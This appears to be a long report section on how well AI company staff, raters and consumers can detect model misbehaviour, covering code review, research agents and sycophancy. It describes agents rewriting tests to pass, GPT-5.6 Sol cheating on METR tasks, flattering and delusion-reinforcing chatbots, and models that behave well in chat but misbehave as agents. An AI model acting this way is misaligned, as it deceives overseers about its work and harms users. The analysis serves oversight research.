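The more alike the staff are, the larger their shared blind spot is likely to be, but public data on their make-up are poor. Anthropic asked its respondents how many years of software experience they had, how many people they managed, which team they were in, whether they did more research or engineering, and when they joined. It did not ask about age, education, nationality, first language or beliefs about AI, and it did not publish a profile of the respondents from the answers it collected. OpenAI's figures on staff use group employees by department.

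There seems to be no public breakdown of the education, age, location, language or opinions of the people who use frontier models inside any AI company, so their similarity is largely inferred from their jobs. Engineers and researchers at the same firm share technical training and a working language, and they have much more practice with language models than the average customer.

The closest measured comparison comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, for which the company surveyed its customers and linked the answers of about 9,700 regular users to their sessions. About 30% had computing or mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. On ChatGPT, people with typically feminine names sent more than half of the messages whose senders OpenAI could classify. Anthropic's survey left out infrequent users, and the company cautions that it does not represent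 the general population. But if a company's regular customers are this unlike the public, their feedback will do less to correct for the staff's blind spots than their number suggests.

The mix of people may matter even within one profession. In the same survey, after adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share in which users delegated a task with little further input was 7.3 points lower. Women also worked with Claude more iteratively and spent more active time in chat. Someone who goes back and forth with a model sees more intermediate answers than someone who hands over a task and collects the result. If staff resemble customers in this respect, a team with few women could see fewer intermediate answers.

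The available evidence suggests that staff don't all hold the same beliefs about AI. The engineers Anthropic interviewed disagreed about whether handing work to Claude was eroding their skills, and about whether they minded. Some expected AI to make their own jobs irrelevant. When the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August 2026, senior people argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The similarity that matters is probably narrower than general opinions about AI. People who disagree about the future of the technology can still all regard a test the model has rewritten as an ordinary nuisance.

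### Whether different people judge the same output differently

Experiments with raters suggest that people differ in how well they recognise unsafe conduct, so the make-up of the user group matters beyond the tasks it brings. For *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan and colleagues (2023) recruited 252 people in the United States and India, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, to rate the safety of 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots. They used a statistical model to separate the influence of the conversation from that of the rater.

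Ethnicity and gender affected the ratings jointly, most strongly among South Asian and East Asian women, so an average for all women or for all Asian raters would have hidden part of the difference. Every ethnic group rated more harmful conversations as less safe, but South Asian and Indigenous raters reacted more sharply. In a borderline case, that difference can decide whether anyone objects.

The experiment bears only indirectly on staff use. Its raters read finished conversations looking for problems, whereas an engineer at work is trying to get something else done. The study compared demographic groups but did not compare people who build models with people who don't. No published experiment appears to have shown the same outputs to AI company employees and ordinary users and measured how far their judgments differ. A developer could run this study cheaply because it already has employees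 and customers to recruit from.

### Outside raters

Besides relying on staff and customers, developers pay large numbers of people, usually through other firms, to talk to models and judge the replies, and they use the judgments in training and testing. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 risk report, reported that roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

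A pool this large probably includes a far wider range of ages, countries and languages than the staff do, although The Next Web gave no breakdown. If the raters worked with a model withheld from the public, that weakens the claim that only engineers have used it. Whether they worked with Model 2 is not public. A flaw accidentally put Mythos Preview within reach of some contractors, and a few of them exploited the flaw to use models outside their assigned work.

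Paid raters are still a poor substitute for the customers they resemble. A rater with a quota to meet can only pretend to be frightened about a lump or in love with the chatbot. The conversations were also mostly short, which Anthropic cited to argue that little harm had come of them, but which also made them poorly suited to revealing faults that develop over weeks. Raters may also judge what the developer has asked them to judge, so if engineers wrote the instructions, the results could share the engineers' blind spots.

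For those eleven months, the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on the raters' traffic. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so reviewers could find the cases later only by going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic did this for one model, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams on the same platforms, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Having 50,000 raters did not reveal the missing filters for most of a year, because a rater with no reason to ask about pathogens would never have noticed that nothing blocked the answer.

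### What experts notice

Staff make up for some of this with knowledge the public lacks. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a gifted junior colleague might propose. A customer without security experience would have accepted it, and might have learned of the danger only after a break-in. Adding millions of inexperienced users does little to help catch such a fault, because each has almost no chance of recognising it.

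Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject of the task. Users did not have to be programmers to have this knowledge, and on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers.

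That finding suggests that non-engineers can direct a coding agent about as well as engineers, but not that they would notice if the agent cheated. Anthropic counted a session as a success when the user achieved the goal and there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. An agent that removed the one failing test would leave only passing tests, and only a user who knew what the removed test was for would have reason to object.

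## How visible misbehaviour is in coding and research work

Programmers have better ways to check a model's work than most other users. They can run a program to see whether it crashes, and software teams keep tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with a known right answer. Teams also record every change in a diff, which shows the old lines beside the new ones, so a reader can find the one line an agent altered in a file of several thousand. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert to the earlier version.

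Someone could notice a fault in an agent's code when the tests run, when the engineer reads the diff, when a colleague reviews the pull request, or when the merged program goes wrong. At an AI company most of these people are experts, while a person who asks a chatbot about a rash has no comparable way to catch a mistake. But tests help less if the agent can edit them, a diff helps only if someone reads it, and research often has no known right answer to test against.

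### An agent that rewrites a test

Suppose an engineer at an AI company maintains a tool that removes duplicate documents from training data. One test runs it on 1,000 documents, 100 of them copies, and passes only if it returns 900. The tool returns 912 because it misses copies that differ only in spacing. The engineer tells an agent to make the test pass and turns to other work.

The agent could repair the tool to compare documents whose spacing differs, or it could open the test file and change 900 to 912. The test would then pass, but the tool would still leave 12 copies in the data. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's check without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The name comes from training, where a model earns a reward for passing checks and may learn any trick that passes them.

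While the agent works, the engineer sees a scrolling list of its actions: it opens files, one test fails, it edits a test file, and no tests fail. The agent then reports, for example, that it has fixed the duplicate-removal test and that all 214 tests now pass. This report may be true even if the agent changed the test instead of fixing the code.

| When | What a person sees | Who could notice | What it takes to notice |
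|---|---|---|---|
| During the run | Actions scrolling past | The engineer | Watching a routine job |
| End of the run | "All tests pass" | The engineer | Asking how the test came to pass |
| Before submission | Two lines of the diff, one with 900 and one with 912 | The engineer | Remembering why 900 was right |
| Review, hours or days later | The same two lines among several hundred | A colleague or an AI reviewer | Opening the test file and knowing what the test is for |
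| Months later | A new model that repeats some passages word for word | A researcher studying that model | Tracing the problem back to one number |

After the merge, the test will fail only if somebody fixes the fault in the tool, and that person may then conclude that the fix was wrong.

The diff gives the engineer the best chance of spotting cheating, but an edited test is weak evidence of it, because tests contain mistakes too. *Between the Commits* (2026) studies a program written entirely by Claude, using transcripts of the sessions. In 15 of 105 code-writing steps, Claude made an error that it later corrected. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three were tests left out of date after a correct change to the program. The right repair was therefore to the test in 11 of the 15 cases, and an engineer who objected to every edited test would mostly have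 been wrong. None of the 15 errors appears in the project's change record, because Claude corrected them before saving the work there.

A colleague may not look at the tests at all. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. That habit would help here. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that among open-source projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. These projects probably save their attention for changes that look risky. Most projects in the sample merged almost nothing unreviewed, but a team that regards test changes as harmless will be slow to find this kind of reward hacking.

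### Cheating in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

An engineer who catches one altered test can't tell how common the behaviour is. METR (2026) came closer to measuring this in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises a model's results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

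METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

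METR did not publish an overall cheating rate, but wrote that it had detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The spread of the estimates gives some idea of the frequency. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so METR must have classed every run on those tasks as cheating. The earlier worked example assumed one failure in 1,000 suitable sessions, which could be far too low for long, difficult jobs.

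But the estimates also exaggerate the difference, because a change in the results on a few of the longest tasks can move the time horizon a great deal. The increase from 11.3 to 270 hours therefore does not mean that the model cheated in most of its runs. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The rate in an engineer's daily work could therefore be higher or lower. Any rate that METR could have published would also leave out the cheating it failed to detect.

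The highest estimate shows how capable the model would have looked to someone who checked only whether it passed each task. METR was looking for cheating and could read the model's raw reasoning. An engineer who accepts a job because the tests pass in effect counts any cheating as success.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI could detect and report these habits, the company would probably detect more dangerous ones too. METR also said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR said their review did not change its conclusions.

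### How much of the code people still read

Colleagues can catch an altered test only if they read the change, and agents now produce more changes than colleagues can read closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business software company, using records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

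| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

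The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. In the week or two after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. reasonably read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If agents had been adding many faults that crashed the product while fewer people checked their work, the company would have had to revert more of that work.

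A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code contains no more faults than before. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. As in the reporting formula, the rate depends on both how often the model errs and how likely people are to see and recognise the error. If errors became twice as common and people became half as likely to notice them, the revert rate would stay the same. He and colleagues add that growing volume dilutes the share of reverts, that the AI label may go to safer changes, and that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The altered duplicate test would probably never lead to a revert, because adding it breaks nothing.

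This company doesn't develop frontier models, but it had unlimited budgets for AI tools, many new code repositories and managers who pressed staff to use AI. In these respects it resembles AI developers more than most firms do. Statements from AI developers' staff suggest that they may read even less code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption at which people manage agents only by exception, and placed Anthropic there. These remarks come from enthusiasts, but Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source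 AI projects and found that human review comments per line of code had declined as output grew. They add that Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" does not require the person supervising to understand that work.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may read changes without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that people made with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents attracted more comments than pull requests from people. Some of those comments may come from software rather than people, since agents wrote 72% of the review comments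 on agents' work in the popular projects.

He and colleagues also found that, after the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. People who review AI code don't seem careless, but the share of changes that get such a review has fallen.

### How often reviewers find the faults

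Reviewers can read a code change and still miss its fault. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting faults and counting how many get through. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test with 65 faults planted in a scientific software toolkit, such as confusing degrees with radians. The toolkit's automated checks stopped 18 of them. An AI reviewer then rejected 46 of the remaining 47, nearly always for the right reason. When the researchers tried other models as the reviewer, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47, and they also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted fault. The original reviewer's result is somewhat inflated, because 11 of the faults came from objections it had raised in earlier work.

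Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can miss a fault if the specification is too weak. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), all 12 programs with planted faults passed their formal checks. An AI auditor then found 10 of the faults and flagged none of the 12 sound versions. The sample is small and the faults are artificial, but as with the rewritten test, a program can fully satisfy its check and still be wrong.

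AI reviewers do worse when a fault is visible only to someone who knows the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on five functions with errors that take knowledge of insurance, tax, aviation or finance to spot. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, and all five review runs flagged something else and marked the code correct. The test was very small, but it shows why it matters that a security engineer at Anthropic could see the danger in a solution that looked clever.

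A reviewer can also notice a defect and still approve the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models plausible but wrong code changes to review. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. Monitoring that counts only rejections would miss these cases, although anyone reading the reviews would see the warning.

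Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search whole software projects and compared their findings with the bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. The best configuration found 20.8% of those bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed that 84% of the models' unmatched findings were also real. Automated reviewers and human maintainers therefore seem to notice different faults, and a company that replaces one with the other will still miss some.

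*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned.

There is less evidence on how people review code they believe to be AI-written. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. Parts of the code were labelled as the work of an AI tool, though people had written all of it. The participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to score how many the participants found.

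People may find AI faults harder to spot than human ones. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a model produces likely sequences of text, so its faulty code looks as plausible as its correct code. People also tend to check an automated system less when they trust it, which is known as automation bias. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 66% of developers said that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable, according to BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code*. Only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, according to SRLabs, a security firm. Sonar benefits from these results, but they fit the finding that people who distrust AI code often don't read it.

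### Research errors that surface late or never

Research misbehaviour is harder to see than a coding fault, because a wrong finding does not make the program crash. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method beats the old one by two points, but the comparison is wrong because some of the test questions leaked into the training data. The code runs and the chart looks normal. Colleagues may build on the result for months before someone fails to reproduce it.

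Outside reviewers seldom look deep enough to find such an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. One said that an AI reviewer had found a fault in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened, and that the fault, if real, invalidated the paper's core data. Research code also tends to get less care to begin with. One employee in Anthropic's 2025 interviews said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

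Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so already knew the subject thoroughly, then marked the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

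The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. But their judgement was poor. They tried promising ideas on small or artificial data, abandoned them when the first tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. One of the original authors called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no usable signal existed.

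Only someone who knew the question well would have seen how large that leap was. Any other reader would have seen a paper with working code and a heavily qualified negative result. The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject". One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A staff researcher who believes an agent's report that an idea doesn't work has no reason to try it again, so the mistake may never be found.

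Even within a run, some misbehaviour was easier to see than the rest. Both agents broke the nine-page limit, which anyone could see from the page count. Both also cut short the period they were supposed to spend exploring ideas, and one had planned 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The finished paper gives no sign of this, and Kirgis and colleagues found it in the logs.

They also searched the logs for reward hacking and found no significant case of agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments to tell a better story. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught each one before the final draft. In a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated so often in METR's tests, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Agents may cheat less in this work because an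 open research question has no hidden test to beat. If so, moving from coding to open-ended research may reduce cheating but make the remaining faults harder to see.

The study covers only two research questions, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose a bias, in that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They have released their reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

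### Misbehaviour that gives users what they wanted

An engineer has good reason to investigate misbehaviour that disrupts their work, such as an agent deleting files, refusing a reasonable request or breaking a working program. When an agent rewrites a test to make it pass, however, it appears to have done what the engineer asked, so the engineer moves on to the next job.

This lowers three factors in the reporting formula. Visibility falls because a satisfied user does not open the log. Recognition falls because the edit looks like a solution, and sometimes is one. An engineer who does recognise the problem has less reason to report it, because they must already reopen a finished job, do the difficult repair and explain to colleagues why the work is late, and filing a report adds to the delay. Research has the same problem when an agent's error produces the result that the researcher hoped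 for, because researchers often present a welcome number without the second check they would give a disappointing one.

Staff will tend to report a model that is slow, obstructive or clumsy more often than one that cheats on their behalf. If a developer also treats accepted changes and completed tasks as signs that users are content, an altered test that nobody notices counts in the model's favour. Training on these signals could make cheating more common while complaints remain rare.

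People other than the user are more likely to object when an agent's misbehaviour harms them. If an agent finishes a job sooner by using computing time reserved for another team, its user sees only a quick result, and the team whose experiment stalled complains. When the misbehaviour harms people outside the company, or whoever inherits the code a year later, there may be nobody on the staff in a position to complain.

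## How visible misbehaviour is in consumer use, and how the two compare

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband or stop taking a medicine has only the answer to judge by, whereas an engineer can inspect the code changes. The consequences of bad advice may also take months to show.

Consumers notice failures that get in their way, such as a refusal to answer an ordinary question or a reply in the wrong language. As in coding, they tend to miss failures in responses that give them what they wanted.

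### Why users often cannot tell

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

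In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The researchers instructed it to treat some participants' conduct as justified and others' as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had heard approval rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had heard disapproval, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Because the experiment compares approval with disapproval, it doesn't show how a flattering model differs from a balanced one.

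The two groups were about equally likely to call their chatbot objective. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) suggests this may be because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that these actions seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

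In the reporting formula, v is high for flattery because it appears on the screen, but r is low. Knowing about AI may not raise r much. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held regardless of participants' familiarity with AI, but they measured familiarity by how many AI models a person had heard of, which is a poor guide to what AI company staff know.

User feedback can favour conversations that might harm the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential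 for harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

Advice can also sound more certain than the evidence justifies. In some conversations, Claude called people it knew only from the user's description "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. The user has no way to test such a judgement, and the person it concerns isn't there to object. But some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

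Dependence is harder to notice because it may not be apparent in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem with suicide and violence, where a request may look harmless on its own because the warning signs were in an earlier conversation. A model now writes short notes on serious warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when relevant. Users keep no such notes about themselves, so to notice their own growing dependence they would have to remember how often they used to call a friend instead.

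### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that users complained at once, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

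OpenAI adjusts a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and training it to produce more of the kind that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

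The usual pre-release tests had good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

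Staff also tried the model by hand, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to the company, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees described a clearer warning to the Times, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The difference matters because managers can dismiss vague unease more easily than a named fault. In both accounts, the company had a warning from staff and good user figures, and went with the figures, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

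The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. One asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

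OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testing by hand, add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The case shows that staff can notice a consumer fault before any consumer does, at least when their job is to talk to the model. The failure came at the last step of the formula, a, because staff reported the fault and the company didn't act on it. The thumbs-up ratings used in training and the figures used for the release decision both reflected what users liked in the short term, so the release figures could hardly correct the ratings. The only evidence of a different kind was the testers' unease.

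Public reaction settled the matter, even though users had also tried the model in the A/B test. The outcomes probably differed because the two groups were doing different things. People in the test chose between answers or came back the next day. The person with the cereal cafe was trying to make the model look foolish and could show the result to others. The change was also sudden, so users could easily compare the new ChatGPT with the one from a week before.

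A gradual or milder change would give the public less to react to. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already received puzzling emails from people who in effect praised its sycophancy, saying that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GPT-5, which flattered users less, became the default in August, about four months after the public outcry.

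### How common dependence and delusion-like conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the broadest estimates. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users that the Times reported, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

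Those figures don't show that the chatbot caused the users' condition, since people already in distress also seek out chatbots. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift the estimates a lot, because the conversations are so rare and its detection system also flags harmless ones. Clinicians also disagreed about which replies were acceptable, reaching the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time.

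Even so, at these rates, staff use could reveal little. If 5,000 employees used a chatbot exactly as the public does, seven or eight of them would show signs of heightened attachment to it in a given week. The real number is probably lower because staff mostly use chatbots for other things, and those few people would be among the least likely to report their attachment as a fault in the chatbot.

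To study emotional attachment, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives much closer detail, drawn from the chat records of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, 391,562 messages in all. A language model labelled the messages, agreeing with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared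 in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

The 19 people are in the study because something went wrong, so these rates can't be generalized to ordinary users. The study also has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the chatbots flattered them more than they flatter other users. But in their records, declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, so a tester who tried a few short exchanges could easily miss them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company is strengthening its safeguards.

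Ordinary test material is a poor substitute for such records. *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of tests for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, argues that general collections of chat logs don't capture the subjects and emotional dynamics of long conversations with vulnerable people. A developer that draws its tests from typical use will mostly test help with recipes, homework and emails.

OpenAI reports large improvements, all measured by itself or by clinicians working with it. After an update to GPT-5, it estimated that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80% in everyday use. Using difficult test conversations and a different baseline, GPT-4o, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers. In the same October 2025 announcement, six months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future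 models.

### Who notices instead

Other people can often see a problem that the user can't. Relatives see someone stop sleeping or cut off friends, and some of them gave Moore and colleagues chat records. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists had investigated others. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

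Lawyers and officials got involved later. Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. A court can order a company to hand over records that journalists would not get, but by then the harm is usually serious. These observers also see only extreme cases, so a psychiatrist or a court is unlikely to notice someone who slowly stops asking friends for advice.

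OpenAI could have looked for distress in its own records, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that its investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

Some employees did know about the harm because it had affected their relatives or friends. They would not have seen it in their own use of the models at work. After Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues told him about difficult experiences of people close to them and offered to help.

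All these channels depend on release. Model 2 can't harm customers because it has none, but this also means that no customers' relatives can complain. The missing feedback becomes dangerous if the company later releases the model, or trains a public one in the same way, and takes months of uneventful staff use as evidence that it is safe for everyone.

### What chat does not show about agents

Consumer use also misses some misbehaviour, mainly because what a model says as a chatbot is a poor guide to what it does as an agent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that a chat reply is harmful because of what it says, so a reader can judge it from the text. An agent does harm when its action goes beyond what the user authorised, which the action alone may not show. For example, a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the user gave permission.

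Models can also apply different standards in the two settings. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes a test that presented each harmful request as an ordinary chat message and in two versions that gave the model tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat versions but often did not refuse the same requests when they had tools. This pattern appeared in all five model families. A consumer who sees a chatbot refuse such a request might reasonably assume the agent would refuse too.

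*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that long experience with well-behaved chatbots can make users overconfident about agents. Its baseline chatbot tests produced no violations, but agents committed violations in scenarios designed to put them under stress. Violations are therefore more frequent in those scenarios than in daily use.

Training can produce this difference. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave chat-style safety training to a model that had become misaligned when it learned reward hacking. The model then looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) places that result in a wider pattern, in which a model behaves well in standard tests and badly when a prompt resembles the data from which it learned to misbehave.

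Dubiński and colleagues reproduced a small version of the pattern. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, which is known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Then they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they told it to put its answers to the same questions into Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, although still only 0.41%.

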